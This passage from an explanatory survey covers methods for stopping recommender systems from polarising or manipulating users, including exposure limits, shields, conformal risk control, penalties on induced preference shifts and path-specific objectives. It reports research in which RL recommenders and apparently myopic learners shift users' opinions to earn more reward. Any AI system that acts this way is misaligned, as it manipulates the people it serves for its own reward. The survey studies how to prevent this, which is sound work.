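The theorem is also limited to harm that comes from shifting people's tastes. It assumes that the platform has already removed everything harmful. If hostile posts are among the candidates, a penalty on showing them changes the ranking even when preferences are fixed. X's negative weight on predicted reports is one such penalty. The remedy for harm from shifting tastes works by shifting them in another direction, so the recommender is still rewarded for changing its users, although for a better purpose.

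### Steering by feedback

A platform can also enforce a long-term limit without training an RL policy. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, argue that RL is hard to apply to large ranking systems and can lead to user tampering. They instead have people set exposure targets for a week or a month, and use a controller to meet them while losing as little engagement as possible. The controller keeps a running total and adjusts each new ranking according to how far that total is from the target.

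Suppose a user sees 3,000 items a month, of which at most 60 may come from low-rated sources. If 30 of the first 1,000 items come from such sources, only 30 remain for the next 2,000, and the controller has to reduce the rate from 3% to 1.5%. In Brantley and colleagues' version the limit is soft, with a penalty for each item over it. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.05 clicks, the platform gains by showing a 61st such article whenever it expects more than 0.05 extra clicks from it. With a monthly total, all 60 could also appear in the week before an election.

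This division of labour suits polarisation, which is slow to measure, because staff can revise the targets after each survey and the controller keeps to them in between.

The recommender in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses feedback to steer users' opinions directly, balancing clicks against a measure of how far those opinions lie from the centre. It estimates from clicks both the opinions, which it never observes, and how strongly each recommendation moves them. It also takes into account that users influence one another. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that the system settles near a locally best compromise, provided that opinions would settle if recommendations stayed constant and that some technical conditions hold. In simulations, it reduced polarisation considerably while keeping engagement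 high.

Those simulated users click according to their opinions, so their opinions can be inferred from their clicks, unlike those of Alice and Bob, the students with identical click records. The measure also counts any strong view on an issue as polarisation, so the recommender succeeds by making people more moderate. Many users who want a less hostile feed might object to a platform that tried to weaken their convictions.

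### Whether harm returns when the penalty fades

If the penalty for harm falls when the harm stops, it may be too low when the harm returns. In the earlier Lagrangian example, the penalty settled at 0.07. Suppose the supply of hostile posts then stops after an election, so users see none. The total is now three below the limit, so each update lowers the penalty by 0.03, and it reaches zero after three updates. If the policy has kept training on the falling penalty, it will show nine hostile posts per session again as soon as the supply recovers.

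Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, calls such a recurrence "replay" and argues that penalties alone can't prevent it. To test for replay, Hiremath introduces a harmful item into a simulated network, lets it spread, waits, then resets the network and introduces the same item again, keeping the policy frozen throughout. Hiremath proves that if the network also responds to the policy's actions the same way both times, the item will on average spread just as far the second time.

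The proof is correct but too weak for the argument, because it doesn't show that a well-trained policy relapses. The same policy gives the same results in the same conditions, so one that had learned to keep harmful items from spreading would do so on both occasions, and the paper's main measure, the second peak divided by the first, would still be about 1. Hiremath accepts that constrained RL can learn to avoid delayed harm. The risk of relapse comes from continued training with a falling penalty, which the frozen-policy test leaves out.

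Hiremath proposes giving the platform a lasting record of where harm occurred. Each part of the network has a "trace", which rises with reported harm and then fades, and a "scar", which grows when the trace passes a threshold and does not fade. The platform then makes it harder for posts to reach scarred areas. For example, a scar that multiplies the odds by 0.37 reduces a post's probability of entering an area from 20% to about 8%. On simulated networks of 250 nodes, the second peak was 33% as high as the first, and the policy kept 82% of its reward. Under a control policy that had the same information and penalties but could not change how posts spread, the second peak was 98% as high.

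The simulation defines harm as posts reaching a designated part of the network, so it does not show how people would react. It also assumes that the platform can tell which area caused a harm that appears 50 steps later. Hiremath warns that if the platform blames the wrong area, a permanent scar makes the error permanent, and that a platform could use the same mechanism for censorship. A version in which scars slowly heal was nearly as effective, with a second peak 38% as high as the first, and would allow a wrongly penalised community to recover.

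## Shielding: blocking unsafe recommendations before they are shown

A shield removes harmful recommendations from the options a recommender can choose. If they are only penalised, the recommender will still choose one whenever the expected clicks outweigh the penalty. A shield also enforces its limit from the first step of training, unlike a CMDP trained on live users. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method. Researchers first combined shields with RL in 2018, initially in computer games, and have only recently applied them to robots and driving.

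### How to compute a shield

An engineer starts with a safety rule and a model of the environment, meaning the part of the world the system acts on. The rule marks some states as unsafe. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the states each action can lead to. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, so it is often much smaller than the model needed to find the best policy.

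Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone crossing a grid of city blocks. Cells with buildings are unsafe. The drone can fly north or east, but the wind may push it north-east instead. An empty cell is dangerous if the wind could eventually force the drone from there into a building, whatever the drone did. The algorithm finds these cells by working backwards:

1. It puts all the unsafe cells on a list.
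2. It adds every cell from which each of the drone's actions could lead to a cell on the list.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing more to add.

From any cell not on the list, the drone has at least one action that keeps it off the list whatever the wind does. The shield allows only those actions. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and current methods can handle some models with billions of states.

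A pre-shield gives the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from. In a feed, it would remove unsafe articles before the rest are ranked. A post-shield lets the system choose, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to existing software, but it can distort learning. Suppose a recommender picks a right-wing article, the post-shield replaces it with a left-wing one, and the user clicks. If the software credits the click to the right-wing article, the recommender learns to pick more right-wing articles. The software should therefore credit the click to the article the user saw.

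A shield's guarantee can be absolute or probabilistic. An absolute shield treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move, so it blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, provided the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In one simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind displaced a drone 5% of the time. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour round the buildings. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between them, and with these shields it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

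### A shield for the thirty recommendations

In the worked example from the theory of user tampering, a recommender shows 30 items to a strong-left user who clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4. Each right-wing item multiplies that probability by 1.1, up to a cap of 0.75, and the recommender gets the most clicks by showing seven right-wing items first.

Suppose the safety rule is that the probability must never exceed 0.6. Working backwards adds no dangerous states here, because the recommender can always show a left-wing item, which leaves the probability unchanged. The shield therefore only has to check the next step. Four right-wing items raise the probability to 0.44, 0.48, 0.53 and then 0.59. A fifth would raise it to 0.64, so the shield blocks it. The other 26 items are left-wing, and the total number of clicks is 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.586, or about 15.6.

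| Policy | Right-wing items | Final probability of a left-wing click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing items only | 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| Best policy with a limit of 0.5 | 2 | 0.48 | 13.75 |
| Best policy with a limit of 0.6 | 4 | 0.59 | 15.63 |
| Best policy without a shield | 7 | 0.75 | 17.95 |

The limit of 0.6 cuts the rise in the user's click probability almost by half, from 0.35 to 0.19. But the recommender keeps about three-fifths of what it gained by polarising the user, and its best policy is still to polarise the user as far as the shield allows. Removing the gain requires a limit below 0.44, which blocks even the first right-wing item, so the user would never see an article from the other side.

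With the type of shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best policy the shield allows is also the best of all safe policies. This suits the owner of a drone, because the shield reduces performance no more than safety requires. In a news feed, it means that successful training will find whatever amount of tampering earns the most reward within the rule.

The recommender will also learn to exploit mistakes in the shield's model. Suppose each right-wing item really multiplies the probability by 1.15, while the shield assumes 1.1 and relies on its own running estimate. The shield still allows four such items, but they now raise the probability to 0.70, well over the limit. The recommender earns 18.6 clicks instead of 15.6, so training favours the plan even more strongly.

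### Small risks that add up

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans is less predictable than this example, because each opposing item multiplies the click probability by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10. An absolute shield must use 1.10 for every prediction. If the factors for the first six right-wing items are average, they raise the click probability to 0.55, and the shield blocks the seventh because it could raise it to 0.61. But if every factor in the range is equally likely, the chance that the seventh item breaks the limit is about 13%, so a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 15% would allow it.

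Könighofer and colleagues show how such permissions can accumulate. Their example has four steps and two possible actions at each: A is safe, and B carries a 10% risk of disaster. The rule allows a total risk of 10%, so a policy may take B once. But at every step the shield calculates that taking B now and A afterwards would stay within the limit, so it allows B every time. A policy that takes B at all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴). Over 30 steps, the chance would be 96%.

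The shield makes this mistake because it does not count the risks already taken. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues accept the same weakness in their own shield to keep the computation manageable (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Goodall and Belardinelli instead give each step its own risk allowance and keep the sum of the allowances within the overall limit (*RECREG*, 2026). They proved that this keeps the whole run within that limit if the system has a safe policy to fall back on and can assess the risks correctly.

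Splitting the total equally is strict. With 10% spread over four steps, each step gets 2.5%, so the shield never allows B, although taking it once would be acceptable. The allowance is much smaller on a feed, which has far more steps. If a platform accepted a 5% risk of pushing a user past some limit during a month of 3,000 items, each item would be allowed a risk of one in 60,000. No experiment on feeds has come close to measuring the effect of a single post that precisely.

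### Why readers are harder to shield than drones

Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, compare a recommender with a self-driving car. Engineers can define a collision, model the car with the laws of physics and add sensors wherever they need them. For a recommender, nobody has agreed on what counts as an accident. Recommendations also compete with everything else a person reads, psychology offers no equally reliable model of the reader, and the software can record clicks but not states of mind.

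Hidden opinions alone can make an absolute shield almost useless. The simulated recommender does not know which type of user it is serving, and each side's items harden users on the other side. Any user could produce any record of clicks, however improbable, so the shield could never rule out that a user belongs to the other side. It would have to allow at most four items from each side and only centrist ones after that. With the strong-left user, the recommender would then get about 5 clicks at best, compared with 12 if it showed only left-wing items. A probabilistic shield could use the clicks as evidence of the user's type, but every misjudgement would add to the accumulated risk.

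The shield must also allow for articles that other people send the user. If the strong-left user's friends may send two right-wing articles during the session, the shield must leave room for both, so it can allow the recommender only two. If there is no limit on what friends may send, the user passes 0.6 in the worst case whatever the recommender does. Every state is then dangerous, and no absolute shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirement.

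A shield also depends on a correct account of what polarises people. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts, apparently from users' own side, to feeds on X, the users became colder towards the other party. If such posts do more damage than opposing news, a shield that replaces the fifth right-wing article with a left-wing attack could make a left-wing user more hostile and still be counted as a success.

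Some newer shields need less prior knowledge. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which changes of state are possible but not how probable they are, and they estimate the probabilities while the system learns. In their example, the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the acceptable limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it. The robust shield may block so many actions that the system never collects the data needed to narrow the range. With the optimistic shield, a platform would learn how much a type of post hardens people's views by showing it to them.

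Other shields need no complete model of the environment. One method, probabilistic logic shielding, typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends it by learning to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. This made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks. The guarantees in *ProSh* (2025), another model-free method, depend on the accuracy of the learned safety estimate. But to learn such an estimate, the system must observe when it breaks the rule. A navigation system can detect a collision at once, whereas surveys of hostility are slow and reach few users.

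Control engineers have worked on a related approach. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) models the recommender as an extra member of the network whose opinion is that of the item it recommends. Each user's next opinion is a weighted mixture of their original opinion, other users' opinions and the recommended item's opinion. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes one of the study's methods as constrained model predictive control, in which the software plans several steps ahead within fixed limits, carries out the first step and then plans again. This can keep simulated opinions within bounds, but like a shield, it depends on a model of how opinions change.

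Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety shield on a recommender. In *Shielded RecRL*, Tiwari and Chauhan (2026) use "shielded" differently, to mean that an existing ranking stays fixed while a language model learns to write explanations of the recommendations.

### Rules on exposure

Platforms know exactly which items they have shown, so they can apply a shield to exposure, though not to opinions. TikTok said in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that its system would not recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. The state for this rule is just the creator and sound of the last video, so the software can check the rule perfectly without knowing anything about the viewer.

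A shield needs some lookahead to enforce rules that set a minimum. Suppose at least two of every ten political articles must come from the other side. A feed that has shown nine articles, none from the other side, has not yet broken the rule but can no longer satisfy it, so that state is dangerous. The shield therefore has to step in after eight articles with none from the other side and fill both remaining places with articles from that side. If suitable articles are sometimes unavailable, it has to step in earlier.

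PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes X's filters for blocked accounts and muted keywords, which run before scoring and so amount to a pre-shield. X also lowers the score of repeated posts by one author, but this is not a pre-shield because a sufficiently engaging author can still appear several times. A source filter could remove articles from low-rated outlets before ranking, as X's filter does with posts from blocked accounts.

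A platform can also list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Liu and Dean describe how YouTube Kids first relied on users to flag disturbing videos. Young children often didn't recognise or report them, and the company later switched to videos from creators it had approved in advance. Such a list is far stricter than a filter for known offenders and would be hard to justify for political speech among adults.

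The closest formal work on limiting a share of the feed concerns fairness. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields for software that makes a long series of decisions about people. The shield tracks running totals and changes decisions where necessary to make the result fair at the end of a fixed period, at the lowest expected cost. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) replaces certain fairness at the end of each period with a high probability of fairness in the short term and a guarantee of it in the long run.

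A platform could use the same idea to enforce a limit of two articles from low-rated sources in every 100, and save those two places for the ones likely to attract the most clicks. But if it counted in separate blocks of 100, a user could get two such articles at the end of one block and two more at the start of the next. Counting over the latest 100 articles would prevent this.

Rules about topics are harder to enforce, because the software first has to recognise the topic. In 2021 TikTok was testing ways to interrupt runs of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, because such videos may be harmless individually but not in a series. In its 2025 risk assessment for EU regulators, TikTok lists "dispersion" of such topics among its safeguards and says some topics may be ineligible for the main feed. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, found few details in the assessment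 about whether the safeguards work.

Some evidence suggests that they are insufficient. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) cites the organisation's research in France, published in October 2025, which found that TikTok still drew young people interested in mental health into spirals of videos romanticising self-harm and suicide. The rule may have missed some videos or been too weak. Even if the software recognised every video on a topic, a rule against showing two in a row would let that topic fill half the feed.

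### A guarantee that needs no model of the user

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting unwanted videos without a theory of how people react. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past data so that the average error stays below a chosen level. Here the error is the share of recommended videos that a user flags with a "do not recommend" or "report" button.

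The recommender scores every video for the user, and the software removes those that score below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the platform sets aside data from n users and calculates R, the average share of flagged videos in the lists they would have received. It then takes the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable share. The second term is a safety margin for the limited amount of data. For α = 2% and 1,000 users, R may be at most 1.9%. With only 49 users, R would have to be zero. If future users resemble those in the data, the expected share of flagged videos will be no higher than α, whichever ranking model the platform uses.

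The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never raises the flagged share, which is not guaranteed. For example, if a stricter threshold removes two harmless videos from a list of 20 that contains one unwanted video, the share rises from 5% to 5.6%. De Toni and colleagues mention a standard correction, which uses the highest share found at any stricter threshold.

Removing videos can leave gaps in the list, and sometimes the only way to meet the limit is to remove everything. The paper therefore fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched without flagging. People often rewatch videos, and in the data they watched for longer the second time.

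The data came from Kuaishou and cover about a month in 2022. About 29% of users flagged at least one video, but over 95% of those users flagged fewer than one video in 100. About 8% were shown a video again after flagging it. Flagged and unflagged videos had similar watch-time patterns, so a recommender that maximises watch time won't reliably avoid the unwanted ones.

De Toni and colleagues tested lists of 20 videos with four scoring models and data from 5,657 users. Unwanted content fell by at least the target amount with all four models. Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality as the target became stricter. Replacing them preserved more of that quality, though both methods lost some videos that users would have liked. The guarantee failed when any unflagged video could serve as a replacement, because users flagged some of these the second time. It held when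 replacements were limited to videos the user had watched for at least a moment.

This was an offline test on one dataset. The guarantee, like the limit in a CMDP, covers only the average across users. A single threshold also affects groups differently. In the test, people who rarely flagged anything got a larger reduction than the target required, because frequent flaggers had the most influence on the threshold.

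De Toni and colleagues assume that what users find unwanted stays the same over time. A recommender that changes its users' tastes would break this assumption, and the threshold would then be based on how users used to react. They also warn that showing the same videos repeatedly could increase polarisation.

Even if the guarantee held, it would limit the posts users dislike, which may not be the ones that polarise them. Readers who enjoy attacks on the other party have no reason to flag them, and may flag that party's ordinary news. A limit on unwanted political posts could therefore work much like the ranking by stated preferences that Milli and colleagues tested, which mainly removed attacks on the reader's own side.

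## Penalising or removing the incentive to change users

Even with a shield, the simulated recommender earned more reward by polarising its users as far as the shield allowed. Chee and colleagues' remedy also rewards a recommender for changing people's tastes, though towards less harmful ones. Other researchers have tried to alter the objective so that the recommender no longer gains by changing users. Some penalise it for the changes it causes, and others withhold any reward that comes from those changes.

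### A penalty for unsafe shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that a platform should predict how a new policy would change its users before releasing it. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns from past records to estimate what each user will prefer next. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the engineers assume a rule linking preferences to choices and train the network to make the recorded choices likely.
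2. The software simulates the new policy. It draws a feed, predicts what the user would choose from it, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats.
3. It compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.

Preferences and items are both lists of numbers, and multiplying the two lists together gives the value of an item to a user. The distance between the policy's effect and a safe shift is

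D = E[Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ)]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that point and sₜ is what they would be under the safe shift. In words, D is the value of the chosen items to the user as the policy has shaped them, minus the value of the same items to the user as they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for s. One is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. The other is the "natural preference shift", which is how preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random.

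Suppose a user initially values local news at 0.8 and partisan attacks at 0.2. A month of attacks would change these values to 0.3 and 0.9, and a month of random posts would change them to 0.7 and 0.3, the user's "natural" preferences. After the month of attacks, ten more attacks are worth 9 by the user's present preferences, 2 by the initial ones and 3 by the natural ones, so the present score is 7 away from the initial score and 6 away from the natural one. If the feed had shown local news and left the user's preferences unchanged, ten local stories would be worth 8, 8 and 7, giving distances of 0 and 1. The penalised recommender maximises a weighted sum of the three scores. With equal weights, it chooses local news, which totals 23 compared with 14 for the attacks, although the attacks bring more engagement.

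The formula counts a change in a reader only if it affects the value of the items chosen. The distance can be zero for a reader who has come to despise the other party over the past year, if they would have clicked on the same attacks a year ago.

#### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users near 80° or 270° choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The table gives the totals over each simulated history for a recommender trained directly on these users.

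| Policy | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues report that RL did 35% worse than the myopic policy when comparing the sums, but 31% better on engagement alone. It gained that engagement by driving users away from their starting point and concentrating them in one region. The penalty prevented the worst of this but reduced RL's engagement by 30%, which is a lot for a platform to give up voluntarily. The penalised policy's high sum is also less impressive because the policy was trained to maximise it.

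The policy's distance from initial preferences is negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), meaning that the items it chose suited users' original tastes better than their tastes at the time. Continuing to cater to users' old tastes isn't obviously good for them.

A platform would have to rely on a learned model of its users, and here the model overestimated the sum for a harmful policy. It gave 7.17 for an unpenalised RL policy trained inside it, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked both penalised RL policies above both unpenalised ones, so it could help a platform choose between policies even though it understated the damage. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

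### Whether a random feed shows natural change

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users' preferences under the policy with the preferences they would develop if they could see and absorb everything available. They use a random feed as a practical substitute because it at least has no policy steering it. But in their simulation, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one RL shifted them to.

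The effect of a random feed depends on users' psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. With random recommendations, preferences scattered around the neutral point. If the random feed is the standard for natural change, a feed that left a committed socialist's views intact would count as causing an unnatural shift.

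A random feed also reflects whatever people post. The most prolific accounts get the most space, and if writers have learned to produce attacks because ranking rewards attacks, a random sample will be full of them. The baseline would then include some of the harm it is supposed to reveal.

The closest thing to real data on random feeds is *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset from Kuaishou. Researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into users' normal feeds for two weeks without telling them. The data show how people respond to videos the recommender did not choose, but not how preferences drift under a random feed, because, as *When Category Means Move* (2026) points out, the videos were randomised within each list of recommendations. No separate group of users received only random videos.

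### Keeping the recommender myopic

A simpler proposal is to reward only the next response, which removes the incentive to change the user, but users still change, as the simulation by Jiang and colleagues showed. In the table above, this myopic policy's distance from initial preferences is 3.7, about half of RL's 7.6.

Myopia can even favour some kinds of harmful influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust. A myopic recommender always shows clickbait, while one that optimises over a long enough horizon stops showing it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

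The opposite case is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The recommender loses 100 points the first time it recommends one to him and gains 100 each time after that, so converting him raises its total only if it plans at least three steps ahead. A short horizon protects Bob but exposes other users to clickbait, so no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

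#### Myopic learners that behave as if they planned

It is also hard to make sure that a learner is myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will later receive, as a news recommender does when it changes its users. They call an incentive to do so hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can lead the learner to act on it.

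Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Cooperate" lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, while "defect" does neither. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, and a basic RL method did. When they added population-based training, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection process favoured those that had raised their own future rewards.

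Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time, although its discount factor was zero. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so when the delayed bonus for cooperating arrived, it was usually cooperating again and wrongly credited the bonus to the present action. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

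Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it has made. On a platform, this would mean regularly reassigning users among the rankers under test. In the small tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except in some small populations.

In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also shifted users' interests further, and context swapping made no significant difference to that shift. Swapping failed because the copies of the service had developed different user populations, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. It would also create a practical problem, because a platform that keeps reassigning users can't measure how several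 months of one ranking affects them.

### Ignoring reward that comes through opinions

A recommender could plan ahead without gaining from changes in users' opinions if its training left out the reward that comes from those changes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) suggests a version of this in which the recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets.

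This works well on the example of thirty recommendations, where showing the strong-left user seven right-wing items first gets about 18 real clicks. A model that assumes the user's chance of clicking a left-wing item stays at 40% predicts 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks for that strategy, compared with 12 for showing left-wing items throughout. The recommender therefore shows only left-wing items instead of changing the user first, and the platform gets about six fewer clicks.

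The approach works poorly when a user's interests change independently of the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine someone who becomes interested in politics on their own and clicks eagerly on the few political articles they see. A recommender with an outdated model of that user would keep showing them very few. Updating the model would capture the new interest, but it would also capture any changes the recommender caused, and nobody has a reliable way to tell the two apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that user tampering has no quick fix.

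#### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and give political beliefs as a possible example. Their objective scores each recommendation a by

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the total reward if the recommendation is a but the delicate part develops as it would have after some default recommendation ā. In the causal diagram of a feed, this cuts the arrow from recommendations to opinions. The recommender can still earn reward in other ways, for example by giving such good service that users come back more often.

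Engineers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a default policy such as random choice, by assuming a rule for how opinions normally develop, or by holding opinions at their present values, as a fixed model of the user does. If they update these values at every request, the recommender can respond to interests the user has developed independently, because it ignores only future changes.

But an agent with the path-specific objective can also respond to changes it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while one with the path-specific objective takes the long way round. If a random error makes the second agent push the person, it then takes the short path because the way is now clear. Similarly, a recommender that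 has polarised someone while experimenting would go on to treat that person as a partisan, and many small accidental shifts could add up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three estimates in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and using random choice as the default worked slightly better than the other two. But interests kept drifting. They drifted somewhat even with a completely random recommender, because the simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topic more often, so it speeds up the drift even when it has no incentive to.

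A path-specific objective therefore protects users only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning side-effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. Experiments on platforms give mixed support. Removing Facebook's ranking did not measurably change attitudes, but switching on X's ranking shifted some political opinions. X's published ranking rule is myopic, so there was no planning incentive for a path-specific objective to remove.

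What a user likes may also be systematically linked to what changes them. If the posts that best match a user's present views also radicalise the user, a recommender with a fixed model of those views will keep showing those posts. Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), in which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman warn that a system can systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence, if that thing is statistically related to its reward.

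A platform can't measure the path-specific effect experimentally beyond a single step, even with unlimited data. The effect depends on how a user would respond to one feed while holding the opinions they would have formed after another, and no real user is ever in that position. Engineers must rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how people change.

### Which changes are wrong, and who decides

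All these methods need a judgement about which changes a recommender may cause. Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid ranking opinions, partly because it might be unethical for a system to promote some political views over others. Removing the incentive to change users means the platform doesn't have to say which opinions are better. Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them the same. They don't want a recommender to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

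A penalty for any departure from users' initial preferences would discourage legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that an AI system can go wrong either by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by impeding legitimate ones. For example, a recommender that never showed a young partisan a persuasive article from the other side would avoid causing an illegitimate change but risk preventing a legitimate one.

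Asking users doesn't resolve the question, because their answers depend on when the platform asks. Bob objects to conspiracy theories before he becomes a believer and approves of them afterwards. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight objectives for such cases and finds a flaw in each:

- Maximising satisfaction at each moment, which is roughly what RL recommenders do when they count clicks, converts Bob if the horizon is long enough.
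- Judging everything by his final preferences makes conversion worthwhile even with a horizon of one step.
- Judging by his initial preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the recommender will keep him one, and will pull him back if he loses interest.
- Allowing only the changes that would have happened without the system gives up any chance of helping him to change for the better, and often leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy.

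Even a system judged by its users' initial preferences can push them to change. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective permits influence only if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to having no system. This protects both the sceptical and the believing Bob, but it again permits no influence in his case. "No system" is also hard to define for a news feed, because someone or something has to order the posts.

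A designer can't identify the right objective from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe a welcome change. If the conspiracy theories were instead a subject that Bob finds dull until he understands it, converting him would look like education. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also stress meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, somebody may enjoy furious posts but wish to enjoy them less. A platform could ask about such wishes before changing a feed and again later, but it would still have to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

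In practice, the company chooses the baseline and the size of the penalty, and few users would know what it chose. This matters most for political opinions. A penalty that holds people near the neutral point favours moderates, and one that holds them at their initial preferences favours whatever they believed when they joined. Limits on exposure also involve political choices, but users and regulators can at least read the rule and argue about it. A penalty based on the distance between two estimated sets of preferences is much harder for outsiders to challenge.

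### No tests on real users so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of safe-shift penalties, context swapping or path-specific objectives on a live feed. The published results come from simulated users, whose reactions the researchers specified themselves. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues lists realistic settings with real human data as future work, and the 2025 paper *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* does the same for policies that adapt to shifts in opinion.

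*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows why the problem matters outside simulations. It reports a large randomised field trial of a temporary campaign that a platform ran to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted and changed the mix of content it showed. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The trial measured engagement, not political opinions, and did not test any of these remedies. But it shows a working recommender turning a short-lived change in behaviour into a lasting one, which an update to a model of the user's preferences could also do.

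A platform could begin with the least risky part of Carroll and colleagues' proposal by training the user model on old logs and testing whether it predicts how people's choices changed under a later ranking that was not in those logs. Even a model that predicts well might not capture users' opinions, since different opinions can produce the same clicks. To check that, the platform would also have to survey users, with a sample large enough to detect small changes in attitude.
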